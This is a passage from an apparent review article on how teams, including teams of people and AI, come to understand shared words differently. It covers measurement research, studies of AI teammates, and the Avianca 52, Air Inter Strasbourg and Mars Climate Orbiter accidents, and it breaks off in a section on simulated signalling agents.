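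Other researchers found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams and found that similarity in both kinds of model predicted performance. Van den Bossche and colleagues (2011) found that teams in a business simulation did better when their members had similar models of the task. However, these researchers measured the models people already had rather than assigning them. Able or experienced teams could have both similar models and good results without the similarity causing the results.

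DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) conducted a meta-analysis of many such studies, including only those that compared teammates' models with each other. Teams with more similar models tended to perform better, whichever way the models were measured. They also tended to have better teamwork, such as coordination and communication, but only when the measure captured how people organised their knowledge. This might matter in a case like Ana and Ben's. A researcher who asked them which concepts were important in a fire would get the same five words from both and find perfect similarity. The researcher would need to ask how they link those words to discover that "clear" has a different place in each model.

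Many experiments that claim to study shared mental models never measure them, which weakens much of the literature. Andrews and colleagues give the example of Bolstad and Endsley (1999), which treated teams with shared displays as having shared task models. Two people can look at the same screen and understand it differently, so the study assumed what it needed to show.

### Similarity and accuracy

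Researchers measure the accuracy of teammates' models, as well as their similarity, by comparing each person's model with a standard. Suppose the fire service's manual defines "clear" as Ana does, and her network matches the manual's exactly. Ana's accuracy is then 1 and Ben's is 0.33, for an average of about 0.67. If Ben persuades Ana to adopt his meaning, their similarity rises from 0.33 to 1, but their average accuracy falls to 0.33. They will understand each other, but both may misunderstand every other crew.

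For some purposes, a team's mental models only need to be similar. People who pass each other in a corridor can keep to the right or the left, as long as they all do the same. But a crew's model of how their aircraft handles also needs to be accurate, because their agreement doesn't change how it flies. Two people can start by agreeing between themselves what "clear" means, but once other people rely on the word, its meaning becomes a fact that the two can get wrong.

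The evidence on accuracy is somewhat mixed. Accurate task models were associated with better results in studies of military combat operations and of a simulated search-and-capture task, but Andrews and colleagues also cite research that found only a marginally significant effect. When nobody can work out an ideal model of a task, researchers measure accuracy against a trained expert's model, and the expert may be wrong.

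Specialists do not need identical mental models of everything, so researchers can test each person only on the knowledge their own role requires, or check that at least one team member knows each important fact. They can also measure how accurately each person knows what the other roles require, which psychologists call inter-positional accuracy. Cooke and colleagues (1998) found that teams often became less specialised over time and their members knew more about each other's roles, and that this increase in knowledge was associated with better performance.

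This last test is especially useful for finding meaning divergence. Ben may have good reasons to keep using "clear" in his own way with the crews who deal with smoke. He only needs to know that Ana uses it differently. Their similarity score would still be 0.33, but the divergence would no longer be hidden, and Ben could ask about the smoke before sending anyone in.

### Believing that a model is shared

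Paired ratings and concept maps take a lot of work. A researcher has to analyse the task first to choose the concepts, and the results are hard to compare between different kinds of team, such as surgical and sales teams. Asking people whether they think their team has a shared understanding is much quicker. Van Rensburg and colleagues combined earlier questionnaires that do this into a 20-item scale for use with any team. It covers five subjects: equipment, how the team carries out its tasks, how members interact, the team's skills and knowledge, and timing. People typically answer such items by rating how strongly they agree with a statement.

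The answers reflect what teammates believe, and a difference in understanding that they haven't noticed doesn't change that belief. Before the fire, Ana and Ben could both sincerely say they strongly agree with a statement such as "My team has the same understanding of our tasks," because every radio message so far had made sense to both of them. The team would get a top score for perceived sharing but 0.33 for similarity. Their confidence might even make the problem worse by giving them less reason to ask each other what "clear" means. Van Rensburg and colleagues accept that such scales can falsely indicate sharedness when people's perceptions are inaccurate.

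Teammates' belief that they share a mental model is still worth measuring for other purposes. People who have similar models but don't know it may not take advantage of the similarity. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite research in which perceived sharing was associated with greater team viability, and measured similarity with better performance. This suggests that the two measures capture different things.

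When one teammate is a machine, people base their belief that it shares their understanding on many different impressions. In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) asked 162 people to describe a successful or unsuccessful exchange with ChatGPT and to explain how its understanding of the situation had seemed similar to or different from their own. They distinguish this perception from actual alignment of mental models. The answers fell into eight themes, including whether the conversation flowed, whether the user was satisfied with the result, and whether the program seemed to grasp what the user meant. One person wrote that "I can use industry speak, and it understands what I mean." The chatbot's fluent use of the jargon is good evidence that it uses the same words as the user. To find out whether it also means the same thing by them, the user would have to give it a case where people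 in the industry would apply the jargon differently from outsiders.

### In heads or in interaction

Nancy Cooke, whose work on measuring team knowledge is the basis for most of the indices above, also raised a fundamental objection to relying on them. She and her colleagues hold a view they call interactive team cognition, in which a team's thinking is an activity that happens mainly in the interaction between members. If so, adding up what each person knows misses much of what makes a team good or bad. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, similarly describe team cognition as a team-level activity founded on communication.

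The objection has some force. A team whose members have very different models may do well because they know whom to ask and do so in time. Another team may have similar models but contain one person who dominates every discussion. Separate interviews would show neither. Cooke therefore recommended that researchers also question the team as a group, for instance by having members agree on a single set of answers or draw one concept map together. The result would then reflect the same personalities and habits of leadership that affect their work. Eighteen years later, Andrews and colleagues found that very few researchers had followed this advice.

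A group answer, though, can miss differences in what teammates mean by the same words. If Ana and Ben fill in a questionnaire together, they will both say yes to "We report when a floor is clear". They will seem to work together very well until they have a floor that has been searched but is still full of smoke. Questioning them separately could reveal the difference beforehand. A researcher could use both methods by questioning people alone first and then giving the group the items on which they differed.

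The two views are also more compatible than the objection implies. Andrews and colleagues treat shared mental models as the knowledge that makes team cognition possible. Mathieu's flight-simulator results fit this, since similar models were associated with better teamwork and, through it, better performance. Interaction in turn changes the models. Van den Bossche and colleagues studied how teams develop similar models, and distinguished building on each other's ideas from arguing about differences in interpretation. Only arguing was significantly correlated with the development of a shared model. People can build on an idea that they understand differently, but if they argue about it for long, they are more likely to find out what the other person means.

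### When a teammate is a machine

These methods are harder to apply to teams that include artificial agents. A person can rate pairs of concepts, but a program may contain nothing that corresponds to such a rating, and a language model's answers to a questionnaire may not reflect what guides its actions. Andrews and colleagues found a handful of studies of mental models shared between people and AI, but none of the proposed versions of these models had yet been quantitatively linked to better team performance.

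Gervits and colleagues (2020) claimed the first empirical support for the benefits of shared mental models in teams of people and artificial agents. They gave several robots a common store of knowledge about the task and the team, and tested them with people in a virtual environment. But they did not measure the people's mental models, so the experiment could not show that the people and robots shared one. Hanna and Richards (2018) reported that better shared models were associated with greater trust in an artificial teammate, but they relied on participants' own ratings of how well the models were shared.

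*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) compared all-human teams of three with teams of three that included one or two AI members. The teams played NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation in which players allocate scarce resources under time pressure. Communication helped both kinds of team develop a common understanding. The mixed teams benefited particularly from talking about actions and stating their shared goals explicitly. People in the mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and perceived less team cognition, but the measured similarity of their mental models was inconsistent. Lower perceived team cognition is therefore not a reliable sign that teammates' mental models are less similar.

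A person may also have to manage agents that give conflicting information. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh asked 80 people to place food supplies and a generator on a map of a storm-struck city. One agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator. Each agent also gave the person a summary map combining information on flooding and no-go areas. In half of the groups, the agents processed this information in the same way and always produced identical maps. In the other half, their maps could conflict. The experimenters included a wrong map in six of the 12 tasks in both conditions.

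Some participants also received a team model, the researchers' term for an explanation of the agents' inconsistency and how it affected the maps. The explanation made no clear difference to decisions when the agents' maps were identical. When the maps conflicted, participants without the explanation made better decisions on average than those who had it, and they also took longer, looked at more information and reported more effort. The researchers think the unexplained conflict made people more vigilant, while the explanation gave others an "illusion of understanding".

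Participants with the explanation improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about one percentage point per task. The others improved by about 0.6 of a point per task, which was not statistically significant. Narayanan and Feigh conclude that an accurate model of the agents helps over time. But the two rates are too uncertain to show that the informed group learned faster, and 12 tasks were not enough for it to overtake the other group on average. The researchers call for longer trials.

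The participants could compare the two maps and see that something was wrong, which Ana and Ben cannot do. If two agents had labelled the same area "accessible", one meaning by boat and the other by lorry, the participants would have had no such warning. The agents with identical maps were wrong in just as many tasks, and nothing on the screen showed this.

### Do shared words bring shared models?

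A machine can also affect how the people in a team talk to each other. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. They describe AI as a "social forcefield" that influences people beyond their direct contact with it.

In the first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to write either warmly or formally. Each participant then discussed the work with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. Participants' utterances shared an average of 3.00 words with the text they had seen, and 2.79 words with text that the other version had produced for somebody else. Any two people who discuss complaints will share many words anyway, so the difference of 0.21 words is a better estimate of the chatbot's influence than the full 3.00. This difference is statistically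 significant but small.

Because the interviewers asked people how a team should approach the task, Riedl and colleagues suggest that the chatbot also affected how people thought about it. But the overlap shows only that a person uses the word "sorry", not whether they have changed their idea of when a company should apologise.

In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. They had to work out hidden rules, such as "a chest has the octopus curse if its gems do not touch". A voice assistant interrupted at fixed times with recorded messages, which were either helpful or unhelpful, in either a human or a robotic voice. The researchers measured how teams' use of a term changed after the assistant said it, such as "gems" where they had been saying "diamonds", and compared this with the change for terms the assistant had not just used.

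Overall, the assistant's names for the main parts of the puzzle gained about 6 percentage points after it used them. After the task, the participants also filled in a six-item questionnaire about whether their team agreed on its strategy. The results for the four kinds of assistant show whether shared words and shared models went together:

| Assistant | Change in use of its main terms, in percentage points | Agreement that the team reported |
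|---|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | +15 | similar to the other helpful condition |
| Human voice, unhelpful | +11 | disrupted |
| Robotic voice, helpful | +6 | similar to the other helpful condition |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | −1 | higher |

Teams with an unhelpful robotic assistant adopted the fewest of its terms, but their members reported strong agreement with each other and often said "we". The researchers suggest that these teams found it easy to treat the assistant as an outsider, which brought them closer together. Teams with an unhelpful assistant that sounded human adopted more of its language but reported poor agreement.

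This evidence is suggestive but weak. There were only five teams in each condition, and the questionnaire measured whether people believed they agreed. The published statistics also contain an error, since F(3, 65) = 5.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.002, not the printed 0.041. The test treats the 69 people as independent, although teammates had spent 40 minutes influencing each other.

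The experiment also doesn't show what the adopted words meant to each person. One of the assistant's hints was that the octopus rule concerned the "separation" between the gems. A whole team could adopt that word while one member thought the distance mattered and another thought it only mattered whether the gems touched. A better test would have been to have each member, working alone, sort a few new chests into cursed and safe, including one with only a narrow gap between the gems.

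### Inferring beliefs from dialogue

Questionnaires interrupt people or come too late to help them. A program that could work out what each teammate believes from what they say could warn a team about a difference while they were still working. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested how well language models can do this. They used six recorded dialogues, totalling 1,142 utterances, in which a "director" with a faulty map remotely guided a "searcher" who was looking for coloured boxes in a building.

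Three language models read the transcripts and recorded each partner's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. Two people did the same and settled their disagreements by discussion. To provide a standard, people also made a record with the help of video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen. A language model acting as judge then compared the records made without video to this standard and counted four types of discrepancy:

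- A contradiction occurs when the searcher and director hold opposing beliefs, for example that the green box is in room 3 and that it is in room 2.
- A false belief is one that the standard shows to be wrong, such as a record that the director thinks a box is green when it is pink.
- An unsupported belief is one that the standard neither confirms nor contradicts.
- An omission is a belief or goal that appears in the standard but is missing from the other record.

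Kowalyshyn and Scheutz combine these counts into a coherence score. They first divide the number of discrepancies by the number of utterances to get a rate, s. The method allows more serious types to count for more, but here they gave all four the same weight. They then rescale the rate:

S = 1 − (s − s_min) ÷ (s_max − s_min)

Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest rates for any record in the study, 0.82 and 3.31. For example, the record by OpenAI's model o3-mini had 177 discrepancies over the 173 utterances of the first dialogue, a rate of 1.02. Its score is therefore 1 − (1.02 − 0.82) ÷ (3.31 − 0.82), or about 0.92. A score of 1 means only that a record had the lowest rate in the study, which was still 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances.

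Adding up the counts for all six dialogues gives these totals:

| Who made the record | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 181 | 18 | 645 | 394 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 8.5B (Google) | 813 | 5 | 446 | 1 | 0.89 |
| People without video | 958 | 3 | 233 | 383 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 931 | 25 | 1,510 | 930 | 0.14 |

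On these figures, two of the models did better than people. People added far fewer beliefs unsupported by the video than any model did, but their records had the most contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse than the others, mainly because it attributed so many unsupported beliefs to the partners.

However, the judging was too unreliable for this ranking to mean much. Each model judged its own record, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the one made by people. When the researchers checked the first dialogue by hand, they found that 88 per cent of the discrepancies flagged in o3-mini's record were real, compared with 52 per cent in the people's record. The confirmed discrepancies numbered 98 for people, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude Sonnet 4. This moves people from third to first for that dialogue, although the counts still leave out any discrepancies the judges missed.

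The score is meant to measure errors in the record, but its definition of a contradiction could also penalise an annotator for recording a real misunderstanding between the partners. If the searcher and director believe different things about the green box, a good record should contain that contradiction.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, used the same four categories to follow differences between teammates over time. Twenty pairs played four eight-minute levels of a video game. Both partners stood on the same tower. The "spotter" had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the "photographer" had binoculars but relied on the spotter to know what to look for. A language model found 1,447 discrepancies in the transcripts, between 44 and 176 per pair.

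Omissions were the most common type of discrepancy and the most persistent. Many pairs had fewer contradictions by the fourth level than in the first, which suggests that they talked through some of their different interpretations, but their omissions tended to continue. One pair with many discrepancies had fewer contradictions by the end, though omissions remained its most common problem throughout. This makes sense, because partners can discover a contradiction when one says something the other believes is false, but they have no such cue when one leaves a fact out.

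The researchers also tried to predict each pair's number of discrepancies in the fourth level from its average over the first three. The predicted and actual numbers correlated at 0.56. As they point out, this could simply mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. It doesn't show that early discrepancies cause later ones. A supervisor might still find it useful to know which pairs are likely to keep having trouble.

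The researchers checked whether these discrepancies matter for only two of the pairs, scoring them on how many details of the targets they had visually confirmed. The pair with fewer discrepancies got eight points out of 19, and the pair with more got five. At one stage, the second pair were unsure whether they were looking at the same water tower. They at least suspected the kind of mistake that the map experiments in the previous section produced on purpose.

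If they had not, there might have been no sign of the mistake in the transcript, as with the map conversations, and the program would have recorded the same belief for both and counted no discrepancy.

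## Accidents traced to a shared word or symbol

After a serious accident, investigators often know more about a misunderstanding than anyone who took part in it, because they have recordings, manuals and sometimes program code, and they know which action went wrong. Their reports describe a proven or suspected difference in meaning between people in the case of an airliner that ran out of fuel, between a person and a machine in the case of an airliner that hit a mountain, and between two programs in the case of a spacecraft lost at Mars.

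### "Priority" on Avianca Flight 52

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. It had left Medellín for New York with about 80,500 pounds of fuel, more than its flight plan required. Bad weather had delayed traffic at Kennedy airport, and controllers made the aircraft circle three times on the way, for 77 minutes in total.

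The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), includes transcripts of the radio messages and of the last 40 minutes of cockpit conversation. The first officer spoke to the controllers in English, and the crew spoke Spanish to each other.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:44 | A controller tells the crew to expect further clearance at 21:05. The first officer replies, "I think we need priority". |
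| 20:46 | The first officer says they can hold for about five minutes. He adds that they can no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport, because "we run out of fuel now". The controller clears them to Kennedy. |
| 20:54 | Another controller turns the aircraft in a full circle to space it from other traffic. |
| 21:09 | The flight engineer tells his colleagues, "they are giving us priority". |
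| 21:23 | The crew cannot see the runway and abandon the landing. |
| 21:24 | The captain says, "tell them we are in emergency". The first officer tells the tower that they will try again and that "we're running out of fuel". |
| 21:26 | A controller proposes to take them 15 miles out before turning back, and asks if that is fine with them and their fuel. The first officer says, "I guess so thank you very much". |
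| 21:32 | Two engines stop. The first officer says, "we need priority please". |
| 21:34 | The aircraft crashes at about this time. |

The crew had some reason to expect urgent treatment when they asked for priority. In its bulletins, Boeing told pilots who were very low on fuel to request "priority handling", and Avianca's procedures used the same word. An Avianca captain testified that Boeing had trained the airline's instructors, who got the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers.

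The controllers said they would do their utmost for a flight that asked for "priority", but that the word required no specific response. They said they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan, Pan, Pan" or "emergency". Once a pilot declares an emergency, the controller must find out enough to deal with it, give maximum assistance and inform the other facilities concerned. The controllers' handbook defined "priority" as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", and the NTSB was concerned that the controllers had attached so little significance to the word.

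The controllers' first response fitted both meanings. They thought the aircraft could hold for five more minutes and would then have to divert, so they cleared it to leave in less than a minute and considered the request met. The crew had just said they couldn't reach Boston, and a quick clearance to Kennedy would have looked like the urgent treatment they wanted. The clearance got the aircraft out of the holding pattern, but the two sides still didn't understand each other well enough to get it onto the ground before its fuel ran out.

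The word "priority" explains only part of what followed, because the next controller never heard it. The colleague who telephoned ahead had heard the request for priority but missed the remark about Boston, and he passed on only that the flight could hold for five more minutes. The next controller therefore treated the flight as routine. If the first controllers had taken "priority" to mean an emergency, they would have had to pass it on, so the difference in meaning probably contributed to the omission, although messages can also get lost in telephone calls between people who agree on what every word means.

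After the failed landing, the captain told the first officer to tell the controller they had an emergency. The word "emergency" would have brought an emergency response, but the first officer never transmitted it. When the captain asked whether he had told the controller, he said, "yes sir, I already advised him". He may have thought that "we're running out of fuel" meant the same thing, but the controllers did not understand from it that the engines would stop within minutes. The NTSB thought the accident might already have been inevitable by then.

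The crew's failure to make themselves clear has several other explanations. The NTSB thought the captain's English was too limited for him to check what the first officer was saying. It judged the first officer's English good enough for controllers to understand, yet attributed much of the crew's failure to limited English and poor knowledge of standard terms. The captain was also tired and under stress, and kept asking his colleagues to repeat things. Rank may have mattered too, since the first officer was 28 and had moved to the 707 only three months earlier, while the captain was 51 and had nearly 17,000 flying hours. The transcript cannot show whether deference made the first officer less forceful with the captain or the controllers.

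The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage their fuel adequately and to tell controllers that they had an emergency. It listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. The other contributing factors were the crew's failure to use a dispatch service, which could have helped them plan around the delays, and poor traffic management by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Wind shear, fatigue and stress had contributed to the failed landing.

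Board member Christopher Hart objected that the standard terms "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and that the pilots had failed to use them. Another member, Jim Burnett, accepted the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it dealt inadequately with the controllers' role. Colombia's aviation authority argued that if controllers had accepted the flight because it asked for priority, they had then handled it incorrectly.

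Hart was right that the standard terms existed, but they help only if speakers know that the words they are using instead don't mean the same thing. The NTSB recommended an international glossary that might, for example, define "emergency low fuel" as 20 minutes until the tanks are dry. Pilots and controllers could then check a number instead of relying on an impression of urgency.

In a separate misunderstanding earlier that day, two colleagues at the FAA centre that limited traffic into Kennedy took the number 33 to mean different things. A supervisor set the programme at 33 arrivals an hour, intending to achieve 28 because some flights would drop out. The specialist who entered the figure thought 33 was the number of aircraft the airport was meant to accept, and told the next shift so. The NTSB did not link the traffic problems directly to the crash, and the weather turned out worse than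 the forecast on which the programme relied.

### A descent angle or a descent rate

On the Airbus A320 of early 1992, a pilot could set the autopilot to descend at a chosen vertical speed or along a chosen flight path angle. The pilot switched between these modes with a button and entered the value for either on the same panel, which showed 3,300 feet a minute as "33" and 3.3 degrees as "3.3".

On 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that the aircraft began its descent at about the correct distance, 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon near the airport. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, it descended at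 3,300 feet a minute instead of the correct rate of about 800.

A nautical mile is about 6,076 feet, so an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses

6,076 × tan 3.3° ≈ 350 feet per nautical mile.

Starting at 5,000 feet, it would be at about 4,300 feet after two miles. At a ground speed of 137 knots, this is a descent of about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft actually hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, after about two miles. It had lost 2,380 feet, which at 3,300 feet a minute takes

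2,380 ÷ 3,300 ≈ 0.72 minutes, or 43 seconds.

Its average descent angle over those two miles was about 11 degrees.

The matching digits suggest that the captain wanted 3.3 degrees and got 3,300 feet a minute, which the investigators treated as a leading hypothesis but did not consider proven. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993), they kept several theories, including an unintentional command by a crew who were mistaken about the autopilot's vertical mode. Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* describes two ways this could have happened. The captain may have forgotten to change the mode before dialling 3.3, or he may have intended to use vertical speed but dialled 3.3 automatically because he had worked out that figure in his approach briefing. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* also lists a failed attempt to change the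 mode and a "very improbable" malfunction of the control unit.

If the captain forgot to change the mode, he and the autopilot interpreted the same setting differently. If he knew the mode but dialled the wrong number out of habit, he understood what the setting meant but made a slip. If the control unit failed, he may have done everything correctly.

Researchers call it mode confusion when a person believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The mode is part of the machine's internal state and determines what the person's next input will do.

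Research by Nadine Sarter and David Woods suggests that such problems are not confined to one crew. In a study published in 1994, they designed a simulated flight to test how well airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that guides much of a modern flight. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could affect them in unusual situations when time was short. The study does not establish what happened at Strasbourg, but it is better evidence than a crash that mode confusion is a general problem, because the researchers chose the situations in advance and tested pilots who had not had an accident.

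The Air Inter crew had instruments that showed their altitude and rate of descent, but the Commission of Investigation (1993) found that the symbols on the pilots' main flight display did not give them the best chance of noticing a confusion between modes. It recommended showing the target value on that display as well, and having the control panel show each value unambiguously in its usual units. The Aviation Safety Network reproduces the Commission's conclusion that the design of the controls could have contributed to the accident, even allowing for the possibility that the control unit failed.

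The captain had noticed an unexpectedly fast descent less than seven weeks earlier. According to the Commission of Investigation, his A320 had reached 5,000 feet a minute while descending in a different mode, and he had overridden the autopilot. Workload may help explain why he did not override it at Strasbourg. The crew had planned to approach from the other direction, but changed their plan again when they heard this would cause a delay. They then accepted the controller's offer of radar guidance to shorten the new approach. Adenot and Nehme conclude from the transcripts that the crew were more concerned about their heading than about their altitude and speed. Both pilots were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on the type, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

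### Pound-force seconds read as newton-seconds

Investigators had much firmer evidence about the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter because they could compare a program's output with a written specification. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and monitored it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it to Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how information passed between them.

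The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Pressure from sunlight gradually made the wheels spin faster, so from time to time it fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to allow for this. The data passed through three steps:

1. The spacecraft sent data about the firing to Earth.
2. A program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file.
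3. JPL's navigation software used the number in the file to estimate how the firing had changed the spacecraft's path.

The specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 1 pound-force second should have appeared in the file as 4.45. It appeared as 1, which the navigation software read as 1 newton-second. The software therefore counted only about 22 per cent (1 ÷ 4.45) of the effect of every firing.

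To see how a small error could matter, suppose that one firing gave the spacecraft an impulse of 1 pound-force second. Dividing by its launch mass of 629 kilograms gives the true change in velocity and the change that the software would calculate:

- True change: 4.45 ÷ 629 ≈ 0.0071 metres per second
- Calculated change: 1 ÷ 629 ≈ 0.0016 metres per second

The difference is only about 5.5 millimetres per second, but after 100 days it would put the spacecraft about 47 kilometres from its predicted position, ignoring gravity and any later corrections.

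The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The spacecraft had a lopsided solar panel, so sunlight turned it more than it had turned an earlier Mars spacecraft with symmetrical panels. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter every day to cancel the effect, but later decided this was unnecessary. Nobody told the navigators what that decision would mean for the spacecraft's path.

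The navigators knew for months that something was wrong. For the first four months of the flight, they could not use the files because of formatting errors and incorrect data about which way the spacecraft was pointing. They relied instead on emails from the contractor about when the thrusters were firing. They began using corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that the numbers underestimated the effect of the firings.

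The spacecraft's position made it hard to tell how large the error was. Navigators measured its speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals movement towards or away from Earth but not sideways, and most of the thrust was sideways. The spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes correctly, in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA thought an early comparison of these figures with the tracking data might have revealed the error.

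The organisation of the project made matters worse. The navigation team had joined shortly before launch, had not helped test the ground software, and seems to have assumed that the orbiter was much like the earlier spacecraft. Only one navigator and a team leader worked on the orbiter, while the same project was running two other missions. When the data conflicted, the team discussed the problem by email instead of filing a formal report that somebody would have had to resolve.

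On 15 September, the spacecraft made its last planned course correction, meant to bring it within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. About an hour before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit, the estimate fell as low as 110 kilometres, still above the 80 that engineers considered the minimum survivable altitude. The team discussed another correction, but had not prepared one and had no time to carry it out. Later calculations put the closest approach at 57 kilometres. The spacecraft disappeared on 23 September, and engineers discovered the wrong units six days later.

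NASA called the units error the "root cause" and listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication, too few navigators, inadequate training and weak testing. Its procedures defined a root cause as the first failure in the chain that better rules, or better compliance with them, could have controlled. This definition favours the original mistake over later failures to catch it. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) puts more weight on those later failures, attributing the loss to checks that did not confirm that the software met its requirements and to a team that missed the chance to catch the error in flight. The investigation board's second report (NASA, 2000) covered how the agency managed its projects.

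Both accounts are reasonable, since the mismatched units explain the navigation error and the weak checks and poor communication explain why it lasted so long.

### Why feedback did not help

The cases differ in how much time people had to discover the problem and in what they could have used to discover it.

| | Avianca 52 | Air Inter 148, if the captain forgot to change the mode | Mars Climate Orbiter |
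|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word or symbol | "priority" | the digits 3 and 3 | a number for impulse |
| What the sender meant | urgent treatment because of low fuel | an angle of 3.3 degrees | pound-force seconds |
| How the receiver took it | a request to leave the holding pattern soon | a rate of 3,300 feet a minute | newton-seconds |
| Available feedback | routine turns and delays | altitude and rate of descent | tracking data and the spacecraft's own figures |
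| Time from first use to loss | 49 minutes | about 43 seconds | more than five months |

More time did not necessarily help people discover the misunderstanding. The orbiter's navigators had months and could see that a calculated path did not match the measurements, but this could have had many causes, and no feedback pointed clearly to the units. Likewise, the Avianca crew could tell that they were flying in a circle, but they could not tell from this what the controllers thought "priority" meant.

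The Avianca crew and the controllers could also each fit the other's behaviour into what they already believed, which gave them a reason not to ask. When the controllers told the crew to descend, the flight engineer took it as a sign that the flight was getting priority. The controllers could take the first officer's agreement to a 15-mile detour as a sign that fuel was not urgent.

Existing safeguards often missed these differences in meaning because they checked something else. The Avianca crew repeated headings and altitudes back to the controllers, but this could only confirm the instruction they had just received. Fixing the format of the orbiter's files made them readable but did not reveal that the numbers in them were wrong.

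The cases also differ in whether anyone clearly had the meaning wrong. For the orbiter, a written specification required newton-seconds. Hart thought standard aviation terms also settled the meaning in the Avianca case, but this is less clear because manuals encouraged pilots to say "priority". On the A320, the mode determined what the digits meant, so a captain who forgot to change it would have been wrong about the setting. The investigators still recommended changing the display because a pilot could easily make that mistake.

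### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators reconstruct what people meant after learning the outcome, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were. The French Commission of Investigation cautioned that the understanding of events behind its analysis might differ substantially from the one available at the time. The NTSB judged the first controllers' assumptions reasonable given what they had heard, even though those assumptions were wrong.

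The records are also weakest on what speakers meant. All three members of Avianca's flight crew died, so investigators could interview the controllers about "priority" but not the man who said it. The surviving cockpit recording begins at 20:53, about eight minutes after his first request. It therefore does not show what the crew said to each other when he chose the word, or whether the captain had asked for something stronger.

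Several things went wrong in each accident, and nobody can rerun the flight with only one of them changed. The Avianca crew might have landed safely if they had declared an emergency while still in the holding pattern, but also if the weather had been better, if they had decided to divert earlier or if their first approach had gone better. An investigation can show that a difference in meaning contributed to an accident, but not how much it contributed.

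Investigators mostly study the differences in meaning that ended badly. The NTSB pointed out that if the first landing attempt had succeeded, only the crew, and perhaps later the airline's dispatcher, would have known how little fuel was left. The crew would have had no reason to doubt that saying "priority" worked, and might have used it again.

For this reason, we cannot judge from accident reports how dangerous such differences usually are. Pilots may have asked for "priority" many times when they meant an emergency, and landed safely because the runway was free. Nobody counted those flights, so we cannot calculate how often the difference leads to an accident, or whether it is more dangerous than other differences that have never caused one. To do so, researchers would need a setting where they could record every message and its result, including the misunderstandings that did no harm.

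## Simulated agents that invent their own signals

Researchers who simulate simple agents have a record of every signal and its result, and they can look inside each agent to see how it would have used the same signal itself.

Many of these simulations build on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, chooses an action. If the action fits the state, both players receive a reward. The signals mean nothing at the start, so the players have to give them a meaning by trial and error.

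In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found that players can succeed at such a game without interpreting the signals in the same way at all. Researchers have usually assumed that successful players share an interpretation.

### Perfect scores and opposite readings

In their version, the two players are in separate environments. The sender sees either red or green, and the receiver opens or closes a switch that the sender cannot see. Each colour has one right action. Both players gain 1 point if the receiver takes it and lose 1 point otherwise, but nobody tells them which action goes with which colour. They share only the signal and the reward. The researchers chose this as an extreme case of teammates who perceive the world very differently, as people and machines might.

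Each agent is the sender in some rounds and the receiver in others, and it learns by keeping running totals of its rewards. As a sender, it adds the reward to a total for the signal it sent and the colour it saw. As a receiver, it adds the reward to a separate total for the signal it got and the action it took. It favours the signals and actions with the highest totals. If no signal has done better for the current colour than for the other one, the agent invents a new signal. It makes some random choices, but fewer and fewer over the first 5,000 rounds. It forgets signals that it hasn't used in its last 20 rounds.

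The totals for sending link signals to colours, and the totals for receiving link signals to actions. Since the agent doesn't know which action goes with which colour, it cannot compare the two. Nothing therefore stops it from sending a signal in one sense and reading it in the opposite sense. Suppose that red requires an open switch and green a closed one, and that two agents have settled on the invented signals "bo" and "ka":

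| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
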